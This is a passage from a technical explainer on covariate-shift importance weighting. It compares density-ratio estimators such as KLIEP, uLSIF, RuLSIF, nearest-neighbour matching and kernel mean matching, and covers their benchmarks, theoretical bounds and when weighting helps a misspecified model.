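The centers c_l are up to 100 randomly chosen target inputs. The kernels are centered on target inputs because the ratio is large where the target density is high, and approximating a function takes more kernels where its values are large.

If ŵ is right, then ŵ(x)p_source(x) is the target density. KLIEP minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true target density to this estimate, which is the average, over the target, of the logarithm of one density divided by the other:

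$$\int p_{\text{target}}\log\frac{p_{\text{target}}}{\hat w\,p_{\text{source}}}\,dx=\text{const.}-\int p_{\text{target}}\log\hat w\,dx$$

Only the last term depends on ŵ, and a sample average can replace it. The problem becomes

$$\max_{a\ge 0}\;\sum_{j}\log\hat w(z_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i\hat w(x_i)=1$$

The objective increases with the weights at the target inputs, and the constraint stops the weights from rising everywhere. The problem is convex. Each iteration of the algorithm takes a gradient step on the coefficients, corrects them towards the constraint, sets any negative ones to zero and then rescales them.

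In the earlier example, with source inputs 0, 1 and 2, target inputs 1.5 and 2, and a kernel width of 1, KLIEP gives the kernel at 1.5 a coefficient of zero and the kernel at 2 a coefficient of 1.72. The source weights are therefore (0.23, 1.04, 1.72), compared with (0, 0.75, 2.25) for KMM. KLIEP's weights are flatter because a sum of wide, non-negative kernels cannot fall to zero at source input 0.

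To choose the kernel width, the user splits the target inputs into, say, five parts, fits ŵ on four of them, averages log ŵ over the fifth, and picks the width with the highest average. (The conference paper's text says the lowest, but its pseudo-code correctly takes the maximum.) If the width is too small, ŵ spikes at the fitted target inputs and is near zero between them, so held-out inputs that fall in between sharply lower the average. Every fit uses all the source examples, which helps when they are scarce and unlabelled target inputs are plentiful.

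Sugiyama and colleagues proved that the estimate converges, assuming the true ratio has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. They also warned that this kind of cross-validation can fail to converge to the right answer under some conditions in ordinary density estimation, and left open whether the same happens in ratio estimation.

*Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) uses KLIEP's objective in dynamic importance weighting, which alternates between estimating weights and training the classifier.

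### Least-squares fitting

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, keep the same kernel model but minimize the squared error between ŵ and the true ratio, averaged over the source. This is the criterion that Miao later used to choose KMM's kernel width. Up to a constant, half of the squared error is

$$J(a)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\hat w(x_i)^2-\frac1m\sum_j\hat w(z_j)=\tfrac12\,a^{\top}Ha-h^{\top}a$$

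The entry H_lr is the average over source inputs of k(x, c_l)k(x, c_r), and h_l is the average over target inputs of k(z, c_l). Unlike KMM, this method gives weights at the target inputs, so computing the score needs no extrapolation.

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) minimizes J plus a penalty λΣa_l, with all coefficients non-negative. The solution to this quadratic program is piecewise linear in λ, so an algorithm can trace the solutions for every λ in one pass. However, "A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation" reports that the path-tracing version is unreliable in practice because numerical errors accumulate.

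Their alternative, unconstrained LSIF (uLSIF), drops the non-negativity constraint and uses a squared penalty. The solution is then a formula:

$$\tilde a=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}h,\qquad \hat a=\max(0,\tilde a)$$

The second step replaces negative coefficients with zero, and the result can differ materially from the constrained solution when λ is small. In the three-point example with λ = 0.1, both coefficients are positive and the weights are (0.34, 1.21, 1.68). With λ = 0, one coefficient is negative, and after clipping the weights average 1.96, compared with 1.18 for the constrained solution. Rescaling removes the difference here because only one kernel is left in either case, but it generally wouldn't with many kernels. Kanamori and colleagues give error bounds that shrink as λ or the kernel width grows.

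The formula also makes tuning fast. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one source input and one target input, refits, scores the removed pair, and repeats this for every pair. A matrix identity gives the result of every refit without refitting, so computing the whole score takes about as much computation as a single solution. The user computes the score for each combination of kernel width and λ and keeps the combination with the lowest score.

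Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, put the direct methods into one framework. The user picks a convex function g and minimizes the source average of

$$g(w)-g(\hat w)-g'(\hat w)\,(w-\hat w)$$

which is the gap between g(w) and the tangent line drawn at ŵ. With g(t) = t²/2 this is half the squared error, as in LSIF. With g(t) = t log t − t and weights that average 1, it is KLIEP's objective. The choice determines which errors are expensive: the squared error is dominated by the largest weights, while KLIEP's objective reacts strongly to a weight near zero where there are target inputs.

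### The relative density ratio

None of these methods prevents the true ratio from being enormous. Relative uLSIF (RuLSIF) estimates a different quantity, with a mixture of the two densities in the denominator:

$$w_\alpha(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{\alpha\,p_{\text{target}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{source}}(x)}=\frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x)+1-\alpha}$$

The user picks α between 0 and 1. The denominator is at least α p_target(x), so the relative ratio cannot exceed 1/α, however rare the input is in the source. A fitted estimate can slightly exceed this bound. Setting α = 0 recovers the ordinary ratio. The least-squares derivation works as before, except that H is now α times the average over target inputs plus (1 − α) times the average over source inputs.

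The drawback is that relative weights only partly correct the shift. In the earlier example of a machine at two loads, the true weights were 0.375 and 3.5, and high-load examples should have carried 70% of the total weight. With α = 0.1, the relative weights are 0.40 and 2.80, high load carries 64%, and the effective sample size rises from 390 to about 460. With α = 0.5, high load carries only 42%, and the effective sample size is about 770. The effect resembles raising the weights to a power, except that relative weights have a hard upper limit. The squared-error score can't be used to choose α, since each α defines a different quantity to estimate.

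### Nearest-neighbour matching

The simplest method has no kernel at all. For each target input, find the nearest source example and borrow its loss, then average the borrowed losses. Counting how often each source example is borrowed turns this into a weighted average with weights

$$w_i=\frac{n}{m}\times\big(\text{number of target inputs whose nearest source input is }x_i\big)$$

In the three-point example, the point 1.5 lies halfway between two source points. Moving it to 1.6 gives the weights (0, 0, 3) and moving it to 1.4 gives (0, 1.5, 1.5), so individual weights can jump after a tiny change in the data.

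A single neighbour is enough, and fixing k = 1 leaves nothing to tune. Averaging over more neighbours would make each borrowed loss less noisy, but the final average over many target inputs already cancels most of that noise, and a larger k adds bias by including source examples from further away. *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) compares this approach with KMM, KLIEP and RuLSIF in a synthetic test of estimating a target mean. Every method had a smaller error than the uncorrected estimate, whose error did not shrink as the samples grew.

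Most theory for nearest-neighbour matching assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region where the density never gets close to zero. That excludes even the normal distribution. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, replaces this assumption with conditions on how the two distributions relate, chiefly that two integrals are finite:

$$\int\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)^2}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}\,dx<\infty,\qquad\int\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{\sqrt{p_{\text{source}}(x)}}\,dx<\infty$$

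The first integral is the average squared weight over the source. The target may have a heavier tail than the source, though in many cases not twice as heavy. For example, if both distributions are exponential and the source mean is 1, the target mean can be anything below 2. With a target mean of 1.5, the weight grows without limit as x increases, but the conditions still hold.

For an expected loss that is bounded and changes at a limited rate with x, Viel shows that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times

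$$\frac1m+\frac1n+\Big(\frac kn\Big)^{\min(1,\,2/d)}$$

where d is the number of input dimensions. With one or two dimensions the error falls as fast as for an ordinary average. With ten, halving the last term takes 32 times as many source examples. If the data lie near a lower-dimensional surface, more general versions of the result depend on the dimension of that surface, and the user doesn't need to know it. The basic estimator ignores target inputs whose neighbours are too far away, but the user can drop that rule when the expected loss is bounded.

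The theorem concerns the average loss of a classifier chosen beforehand, so it doesn't by itself justify training with these weights. It also doesn't directly cover error rates, because the expected 0–1 loss usually jumps at the classifier's decision boundary, which violates the smoothness condition.

### Comparison with KMM

| Method | Weight for a new input | Criterion for tuning | Bounded weights | Main cost |
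|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMM | No | None | Yes, by the cap B | Quadratic program with an n-by-n matrix |
| Two densities | Yes | Held-out likelihood, one density at a time | No | Kernel sums over both samples |
| Classifier | Yes | Ordinary cross-validation | No | Iterative fit to n + m inputs |
| KLIEP | Yes | Log score on held-out target inputs | Only if the user adds a limit | Iterative fit of up to 100 coefficients |
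| uLSIF | Yes | Exact leave-one-out squared error | No | Linear system with up to 100 unknowns |
| RuLSIF | Yes | Held-out squared error, for a fixed α | Nearly: the true value is at most 1/α | As for uLSIF |
| Nearest neighbour | Only by counting again | None needed for k = 1 | No | One neighbour search per target input |

The relative speed of these methods depends on the sample size. Kanamori and colleagues considered KLIEP and logistic regression slower than KMM because their objectives contain logarithms and exponentials, while KMM's is quadratic. That is plausible for a few hundred source examples. With tens of thousands, KMM's matrix becomes the bottleneck, while uLSIF's linear system stays the same size.

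KMM's clear advantage is the cap on the weights. Its clear weakness is tuning, and the best-known benchmark shows how much that can matter.

### What the benchmarks found

Sugiyama and colleagues used nine public datasets, five for regression and four for classification, with 7 to 21 input variables. In each trial, they rescaled the inputs to lie between 0 and 1 and picked one variable at random. They accepted a candidate for the target sample with probability 4x² if that variable's value x was below one half, and always if it was above. They then drew the source sample uniformly from the remaining examples. They ran 100 trials per dataset, each with 100 labelled source examples and 500 target inputs. The model was a weighted least-squares fit with 50 Gaussian kernels, kept small so that it would be misspecified. They chose its settings by importance-weighted cross-validation, which also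 uses the weights to correct the validation error.

The table shows the average target error relative to training without weights. The first column is from the paper, and the other two are averages of its results for each type of dataset.

| Method | All nine | Five regression | Four classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP, tuned | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Two densities, tuned | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
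| Logistic classifier, tuned | 1.07 | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| KMM, width 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| KMM, width 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| KMM, width 1 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.98 |

KMM's result depended heavily on the kernel width. At a width of 0.01, hardly any two inputs count as similar, so KMM gives nearly equal weights and changes almost nothing. At a width of 1, KMM nearly doubled the error on one regression dataset, where KLIEP reduced it by 14%. These widths are among the three reported as representative of the ten tested.

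They concluded that KLIEP was slightly better than KMM at its best width, which is true of the overall average. On the four classification datasets, however, KMM with a width of 0.3 did better than KLIEP. If the user could have picked the best of the three widths for each dataset, KMM's overall average would have been 0.95, the same as KLIEP's. That choice requires target labels, so KLIEP's advantage in this test is mostly that it can be tuned without them. The differences are also modest compared with the variation between trials, which had an average standard deviation of around 0.35 to 0.5.

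The same paper measured how accurately each method recovered known weights, using two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in a single dimension. As the number of dimensions rose from 1 to 20, the error from dividing two estimated densities increased sharply, and tuned KLIEP was more accurate than the tuned logistic classifier. The comparison with KLIEP is a little unfair to the classifier, which used Gaussian kernels instead of the raw inputs. The logarithm of the true ratio is x₁ − ½, where x₁ is the first input variable, so logistic regression on the raw inputs would have had exactly the right form.

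Errors in the weights also affect later choices, such as how strongly to regularize a model for the target. The 2016 comparison that included the ratio of two fitted normals tested four estimators, including KLIEP, for this purpose. Using their weights tended to result in too little regularization.

More recently, *KMM-CP* compares estimators on five molecular datasets, which cover properties such as toxicity and activity against HIV. The target was the 15% of molecules furthest from the center of each dataset, so overlap was poor by design. Each method estimated weights from 64 numbers that a neural network produced for each molecule. The score was the gap between the promised and actual probability that a set of predicted labels contains the right one, averaged over promised probabilities from 50% to 90% and over five runs.

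Averaged over the five datasets, the gap was 0.24 without weights and 0.24 with weights from two densities estimated in all 64 dimensions. Reducing the inputs to 8 dimensions before estimating the densities lowered the gap to 0.14. The gap was 0.18 with the logistic classifier's weights and 0.11 with KMM weights capped at 30. KMM beat the classifier on four of the five datasets. On the HIV data, the classifier's weights increased the gap from 0.19 to 0.30.

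These results favor capped weights when overlap is poor. However, they concern the coverage of label sets rather than classification accuracy, and the comparison does not include KLIEP, uLSIF or RuLSIF. The selective variant of KMM did best, with an average gap of 0.06, but it made predictions for only about half of the target molecules.

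## How overlap, dimension and sample size limit the weights

Poor overlap makes the true weights large, and large weights increase the variance of weighted estimates even when the weights are exactly right. The size of this effect is easiest to see with normal distributions, because the second moment of the weights then has a simple formula.

### The price of exact weights

Suppose an input feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both source and target, with a mean of 0 in the source and μ in the target. The weight and its average square over the source are

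$$w(x)=e^{\mu x-\mu^2/2},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w^2]=e^{\mu^2}$$

In a large sample, the effective fraction (the effective sample size divided by n) is about one over this average square, or exp(−μ²). That is 37% at μ = 1 and 1.8% at μ = 2, where half of the total weight falls on the 2.3% of source examples above 2.

With several independent features, the average squares multiply and the exponents add:

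| Shift | Effective fraction | Source examples for an effective size of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, by 1 standard deviation | 37% | 270 |
| One feature, by 2 | 1.8% | 5,500 |
| One feature, by 3 | 0.012% | 810,000 |
| Ten features, by 0.5 each | 8.2% | 1,200 |
| Fifty features, by 0.5 each | 0.00037% | 27 million |

When one feature shifts by half a standard deviation, the best possible guess at whether a single reading came from the source or the target is right only 60% of the time. With fifty such features, the best guess is right 96% of the time, so the two samples are nearly separate even though every input is possible in both. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a source that does not cover the target at all as typical of many modern high-dimensional problems.

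The number of features matters less if they are correlated. Ten copies of the same reading, each shifted by 0.5, count as one feature and leave an effective fraction of 78% of the sample. A shifted feature reduces this fraction by the same amount whether or not it is related to the label. If five of the ten independent features are irrelevant to the label in both source and target, dropping them raises the effective fraction from 8% to 29%.

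A wider target is worse than a shifted one. If the means are equal and the target variance is v times the source variance, the effective fraction is √(v(2 − v)), which is 87% at v = 1.5 and 44% at v = 1.9. At v = 2, the average squared weight becomes infinite, and the effective fraction tends to zero as the sample grows.

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 in the source and 10 in the target. The source covers the middle of the target, but the most extreme of n source examples lies about √(2 log n) from the mean and has a weight of the order of n^0.99, which grows almost as fast as the sample size. With 1,000 examples, that point is around 3.7 from the mean and its weight is over 900 times the weight at the center, yet 71% of the target lies further out.

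Their other example keeps the standard deviations equal and moves the target mean far away. With μ = 6 and 1,000 source examples, the weights usually average less than 0.1, because the sample contains almost none of the inputs that would get large weights. The weighted estimates of the error rate and the accuracy are both close to zero, although they should add up to 1. Rescaling the weights makes the two estimates add up to 1, but the largest weight then tends to dominate the rest.

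The same problem makes the effective sample size misleading when it is computed from the sample. At μ = 3, the formula above gives 1,000 examples an effective size of 0.12. The value computed from the sample cannot fall below 1, so it is at least eight times too high. A low value is still a useful warning, but a high one doesn't prove that the sample covers the part of the target distribution that matters.

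### From the maximum weight to the second moment

Early guarantees for weighted learning relied on an upper limit B on the true weight. For a fixed classifier with a loss between 0 and 1, by Hoeffding's inequality, the average weighted loss on n source examples is within B√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target risk with probability at least 1 − δ. If the largest weight is 100, then with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence the margin is 1.36, which is useless for a risk that must lie between 0 and 1.

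Cortes and colleagues replace most of the dependence on the maximum with the average squared weight. Their analysis assumes that the user knows the weights exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{target}}\le\hat R_w+\frac{2B\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where R̂_w is the weighted source loss. The maximum now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n. If the average squared weight is 3 in the same example, the margin falls from 1.36 to 0.062. Rare large weights are therefore tolerable as long as they contribute little to the average square.

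The maximum can also be infinite, as it is for any two normal distributions with equal variances and different means. For this case the paper proves a bound that holds for a whole set of candidate classifiers at once, and so covers a classifier chosen by weighted training:

$$R_{\text{target}}\le\hat R_w+2^{5/4}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}\left(\frac{p\log(2en/p)+\log(4/\delta)}{n}\right)^{3/8}$$

The pseudo-dimension p measures how flexible the set of classifiers is. The exponent 3/8 is slightly worse than the usual 1/2, so halving the margin takes more than six times as many examples instead of four times as many. The constants are also loose. For one feature shifted by one standard deviation and p = 10, the margin is 0.67 with 10,000 examples and still 0.14 with a million. The formula is too loose to be useful for certifying a classifier, but it shows that a finite second moment of the weights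 is enough for learning to succeed given enough examples.

The dependence on the second moment is also partly unavoidable. The paper shows that, with a small but fixed probability, the gap for some classifier in the set is at least √((E[w²] − 1)/4n). This result holds when the weights have an upper limit, the sample is large enough and the set includes a classifier that is always wrong.

A two-dimensional experiment illustrates the threshold. The source and target were different mixtures of two normal distributions. A point's label depended on whether it was inside a circle, and the classifiers were straight lines touching the circle. The second moment of the weights is finite if the source's standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the target's. The weighted classifier learned fairly quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples and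 varied widely between the 40 runs.

Capping did not help in this experiment. At the ratio of 0.75, nothing changed until the cap affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then the error went up. The weights were exact, and Cortes and colleagues expect capping to be less useful when large weights are real than when they come from estimation error. That may be why capped KMM weights did well on the molecular data, where every weight was an estimate. A gentler correction worked better. It sorts the examples by weight, divides them into groups and gives each example its group's average weight. With the number of groups chosen by cross-validation, learning was faster than with the exact weights.

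### What a small mismatch guarantees

KMM has to estimate the weights, so its guarantees start from the quantity it minimizes. Suppose the true weights never exceed B. Even these weights don't match the averages of two finite samples exactly, and Gretton and colleagues showed in 2009 that the remaining mismatch is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2}{n}+\frac1m}$$

with n source and m target examples. If the constraints allow the true weights, the KMM solution has a mismatch at least as small, because it is the minimum.

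The factor B² applies only to the source term. If B = 10, the source sample must be 100 times as large as the target sample for the two terms to be equal. *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* (Yu and Szepesvári, 2012) gives a version of the bound with explicit constants. For a Gaussian kernel, B = 10 and 1,000 target inputs, the mismatch is at most 0.86 with 1,000 source examples and 0.12 with 100,000, at 95% confidence. Two distributions can be at most 1.41 apart under this kernel, so the bound of 0.86 is not very informative.

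Gretton and colleagues then bound the difference between the weighted source loss and the target loss by two terms. Leaving out constants, they are

$$L\times\text{mismatch}\;+\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

where L is the norm of the expected loss as a function in the kernel's space. The first term covers the inputs, and the second covers the randomness of the labels, which a few heavily weighted examples cannot average out. Lowering KMM's cap on the weights usually increases the first term and decreases the second.

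These bounds do not imply that the estimated weights are close to the true ones. Suppose that two of 1,000 source examples are a tenth of a kernel width apart and each has a true weight of 2. Giving them weights of 0 and 4 instead moves the weighted feature average by only 0.0002, far less than the sampling error, so KMM can barely distinguish the two solutions. A smooth expected loss is almost the same at both points, so its weighted average hardly changes either. The second term does increase, because the sum of the two squared weights rises from 8 to 16. The bounds therefore do not justify interpreting individual weights, for example to find out which training records matter most in the target.

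### Convergence rates for kernel mean matching

The first term assumes that the expected loss lies in the kernel's space. Yu and Szepesvári object that this assumption cannot be verified and is almost certainly false in practice. They study how well KMM estimates the target average of an outcome between 0 and 1 when the assumption fails. The outcome can be a classifier's loss, so the results apply to ranking trained classifiers without target labels. They assume covariate shift, independent examples, a bounded region of inputs and true weights of at most B.

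The proof approximates r(x), the expected outcome at each input x, with a function h in the kernel's space and splits the error into parts. Label noise and the randomness of the source sample contribute errors of order B/√n. The matching error for h is at most twice the norm of h times the mismatch above. The remaining error is the difference between r and h, multiplied by at most B.

If r itself lies in the kernel's space, h can equal r and the last part vanishes. With a Gaussian kernel, the bound is then

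$$\big(1+2\lVert r\rVert\big)\sqrt{2\left(\frac{B^2}{n}+\frac1m\right)\log\frac6\delta}$$

This is the parametric rate, the same 1/√n as for an ordinary average, but the constants are again large. With a norm of 1, weights up to 5 and 10,000 examples on each side, the bound is 0.47 at 95% confidence.

If r lies outside the space, a more complicated h approximates it better but has a larger norm, which multiplies the mismatch. A universal kernel has the same trade-off, because an h close enough to r can have a very large norm.

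The rate depends on how quickly the norm has to grow. Suppose the best approximation with norm at most R has an error proportional to R^(−θ/2), where a larger θ means a better fit between r and the kernel. The bound then shrinks as n^(−θ/(2θ+4)) + m^(−θ/(2θ+4)), which approaches the parametric rate as θ grows. KMM achieves this rate without requiring θ as an input.

In the worst case, the approximation error falls only as (log R)^(−s) for some positive s, and the bound shrinks roughly as (log N)^(−s), where N = nm/(n + m). The table shows what each rate means for a user who starts with 1,000 source and 1,000 target examples, using only the leading term of each bound.

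| Fit between r and the kernel | Rate | Examples on each side to halve the bound | To reduce it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| r is in the kernel's space | n^(−1/2) | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Polynomial approximation, θ = 2 | n^(−1/4) | 16,000 | 10 million |
| Logarithmic approximation, s = 1 | 1/log N | 500,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The logarithmic case can occur with the Gaussian kernel, the most popular choice. Functions in this kernel's space have derivatives of every order, and under mild conditions the polynomial rate requires r to have them too. If r is less smooth, only the logarithmic result remains, and it requires r to be continuous. The jump in the expected 0–1 loss is the obstacle, as it was for Viel's theorem on nearest-neighbour matching, so none of the three results covers an ordinary error rate with a Gaussian kernel. The expected log loss of a smooth probabilistic classifier is a better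 candidate for these results, provided that p(y|x) is also smooth.

These are upper bounds, so a slow rate doesn't prove that KMM performs badly. The same caution applies to the paper's comparison of KMM with the plug-in method, which fits a regression to the source outcomes and averages its predictions over the target inputs. The best rate Yu and Szepesvári could derive for the plug-in method was n^(−1/4), and they concluded that KMM was superior.

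*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* re-examined that conclusion in 2025 for the simplest case, where r lies in the kernel's space. If the norm of r is at most M, KMM needs on the order of (MB/ε)² source examples and (M/ε)² target inputs for an error of ε. With M = 1, B = 5 and ε = 0.05, that is 10,000 and 400, leaving out constants. The paper shows that a plug-in method minimizing the absolute error on the source needs no more data than this. The standard analysis of KMM therefore doesn't explain why KMM often does better in experiments.

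### Guarantees that restrict the densities

The main results of *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* restrict the source and target distributions rather than r, which can be any bounded function, including one with jumps. This suits error rates better than restricting r does.

The first result is for two normal distributions in d dimensions. Fitting a normal distribution to each sample and dividing the densities takes on the order of d²/ε² examples to get an error of at most ε, or d/ε² if the features are independent with a known variance of 1. With ten features and ε = 0.05, the second formula gives 4,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. This growth with dimension is much milder than in the table of shifted features because the theorem assumes that the distance between the two means stays below a constant. If every additional feature shifts by 0.5, that distance keeps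 growing, and the number of examples needed again grows exponentially.

A more general result covers any pair of distributions that the user can estimate accurately. It assumes that at most a fraction ε of target inputs have a true weight above B/4. The method divides the estimated target density by the estimated source density and gives a weight of zero to any source example whose estimated weight exceeds B. Of the order of B²/ε² labelled source examples are then enough, in addition to the data for estimating the densities. The source density must be estimated B times as accurately as the target density, measured by the total area between the estimated and true curves, which fits the earlier observation that errors in the denominator do more damage. Dropping the extreme weights limits this damage, so dividing two density estimates is a sounder method than its reputation suggests, at least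 for distributions that are easy to learn.

For logistic regression, the paper gives what it describes as the first guarantee of this kind. The guarantee applies when source and target belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal, gamma or Poisson. The log of the density ratio is then linear in suitable features. The proof shows that a classifier with nearly the best possible log loss corresponds to a pair of densities close to the true ones, although the method never computes these densities. The general result then applies, again after dropping large weights. Kernel logistic regression has a similar guarantee when the log ratio lies in the kernel's space.

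These two theorems require a sample size that grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the error takes 256 times as much data. Much of this requirement is probably an artifact of the proof. Under a sharper analysis for normal distributions with known variances, the same logistic regression needs only about d/ε² examples once the sample exceeds roughly d log d.

No method can fully compensate for poor overlap. The paper shows that if the weight exceeds B on a region containing a fraction 2ε of the target, any method needs at least on the order of B/ε labelled source examples, even when both densities are known. For example, if the region holds 2% of the target and the weight there is 100, it holds only 0.02% of the source, so on average one source example in 5,000 falls there. Until one does, the classifier could be right or wrong on the whole region.

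### When the data cannot reveal the weights

All of these positive results assume that something is smooth or easy to learn. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, show that without such an assumption, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, and with a small set of classifiers that includes a perfect one for the target.

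For example, suppose an input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, which allows about 10¹² different inputs. A random half of them have label 1 and the rest have label 0. The source covers all inputs evenly. The target covers either only the inputs with label 1 or only those with label 0, and the user has to choose between a classifier that always answers 1 and one that always answers 0.

Covariate shift and overlap both hold here, and the true weights are 0 and 2. A user who knew the weights would lose half of the source sample and could solve the problem with a single example of nonzero weight. But an unlabelled target input gives no information about the weights unless it matches a labelled source example. With a million labelled source examples and a million unlabelled target inputs, the expected number of matches is about one.

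The weights are small enough not to cause high variance, but the data contain little information about them. A Gaussian kernel wouldn't help, because neighbouring inputs have unrelated labels and unrelated weights.

The number of matches depends only on the product of the two sample sizes, so a thousand labelled source examples and a billion unlabelled target inputs would do as well as a million of each. This agrees with Ben-David and Urner's positive result that, in some settings, most of the required data can be unlabelled target inputs, and the labelled source sample can be as small as in ordinary learning without a shift. Unlabelled target data are usually much cheaper to collect, though in high dimensions the number needed may still be too large to obtain.

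Reweighting can also do harm without any warning in the data. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that some pairs of tasks cannot be told apart using their labelled source data and unlabelled target data, even though reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one task and makes it much worse in the other.

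## When weighted training improves a classifier

Weighted training helps most when a classifier cannot be right everywhere and reducing its errors on some inputs increases them on others. Suppose a machine runs at low or high load, and its vibration reading is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 3 at either load. A reading above 1 means a fault at low load, and a reading above 2 means a fault at high load. Low load makes up 80% of the source data and 30% of the target data. The user records the load, but the alarm must use a single threshold for both.

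A threshold t between 1 and 2 misses faults on (t − 1)/3 of low-load readings and raises false alarms on (2 − t)/3 of high-load readings. Unweighted training gives t = 1, with an error of 6.7% in the source and 23.3% in the target. Weighted training gives t = 2, which reduces the target error to 10%. A classifier with a separate threshold for each load makes no errors in the source or the target, so weighting cannot improve it.

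The single-threshold alarm is misspecified because no threshold reproduces the true relation between readings and faults. Nearly all real models are misspecified to some degree, so in practice the choice to use weights depends on whether the misfit causes more error than the variance that the weights add.

### A straight line through a cubic

Huang and colleagues tested KMM on an example from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The example is a regression problem, which makes the effect of weighting easy to calculate. The model is a straight line, and the outcome is y = −x + x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Inputs are normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in the source and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 in the target.

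For normal inputs with mean μ and variance σ², the covariance of x and x³ is 3σ²(μ² + σ²), so the best-fitting line has the slope

$$-1+3(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

The slope of the best line is −1 + 3(0.25 + 0.25) = +0.5 in the source and −1 + 3(0.09) = −0.73 in the target. The signs differ because the cubic falls near zero, where the target inputs are, and rises above 0.58, where many of the source inputs are. In the target, the source's best line has a mean squared error of 0.293. The target's best line has an error of 0.094, of which 0.09 is noise that no model could remove.

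Weighting by the density ratio moves the fitted line from the first slope to the second as the sample grows. The shift is mild enough for weighting to be practical, with no weight above 3.64 and an effective sample size of about 42% of the full sample.

Shimodaira's compromise raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In this example, the weighted source is still a normal distribution, lying between the source and the target, so the slope formula applies for every exponent. The excess error in the table is the target error of the limiting line minus that of the best line.

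| Exponent | Slope | Excess target error | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0.199 | 100% |
| 0.25 | −0.28 | 0.020 | 80% |
| 0.5 | −0.55 | 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.0003 | 49% |
| 1 | −0.73 | 0 | 42% |

An exponent of 0.25 removes 90% of the excess error and reduces the effective sample size by only a fifth. Further increases in the exponent remove much less error.

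A small exponent is not necessarily the best choice here. With 100 source examples and exact weights, the usual large-sample approximation gives an expected excess error of about 0.0040 for full weights and 0.0061 for their square roots. The square roots would have the lower error only below about 26 examples, where the approximation is unreliable. With a stronger shift or errors in the weights, they would remain better up to larger sample sizes.

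Shimodaira chose the exponent with an information criterion, a formula that estimates the target loss from the source data. Huang and colleagues point out that the criterion requires the user to know the target density. The source density may be known, fitted as a normal distribution, or estimated with kernels.

Huang and colleagues drew 100 source and 100 target points in each of 100 trials and compared three weighted fits. KMM had a lower average target loss than either the criterion's weights or the exact density ratio. KMM's estimated weights could beat the exact ratio because the ratio corrects for the difference between the two distributions, while KMM also corrects for chance variation in the two samples. If the 100 source points happen to include too few inputs near zero, KMM gives those inputs more weight. The comparison also measured the loss on the same target points that KMM had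 matched, which probably helped KMM.

### When equal weights are enough

If the true relation is instead y = −x and everything else stays the same, a straight line is the right model, so the weighted and unweighted fits both converge to the correct slope of −1. With 100 examples, the expected excess error in the target is about 0.0021 without weights and 0.0038 with them. Weighting reduces precision as much as discarding 43% of the data would, and it has no benefit here.

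The relation y = −x + cx³ lies between these two cases, and c controls how much it curves. At 100 examples, weighting starts to help when c reaches about 0.09, roughly a tenth of the original curvature. At 10,000 examples, the threshold is about 0.009. Variance shrinks as data accumulate but the error from misspecification doesn't, so a large sample favors weighting unless the model is very nearly right.

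Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the general argument for models that predict a probability p_θ(y|x) and learn by maximum likelihood, which is to say by minimizing the log loss. Suppose some parameter setting θ* gives the true probabilities. At any input x, the expected log loss of another setting θ exceeds that of θ* by

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]\ge 0$$

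This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of label probabilities, and it is never negative. Since θ* is at least as good as any other parameter value at every input, it is at least as good on average over any distribution of inputs. It therefore minimizes both the source risk and the target risk, and the user can look for it with unweighted source data.

The argument rests on three conditions. The model must be able to represent the true probabilities at both source and target inputs. The true probabilities must minimize the expected loss at each input, as they do for log loss (for regression, the true mean minimizes expected squared error). The source inputs must also vary enough to determine the parameters. If load never varies in the source, for example, more source data won't help estimate its coefficient. Tian shows that for linear regression, the excess target error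 shrinks at the ordinary rate of 1/n when all three conditions hold.

A correctly specified model can predict well even where the source and target inputs don't overlap. If the true relation is a straight line, a line fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 can be extended to 5, although its error there will be larger. Importance weighting can't help with a target at 5, because there are no source examples there to weight. But extending the line requires the user to trust the model in a region without any labels.

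### Flexible models with little data

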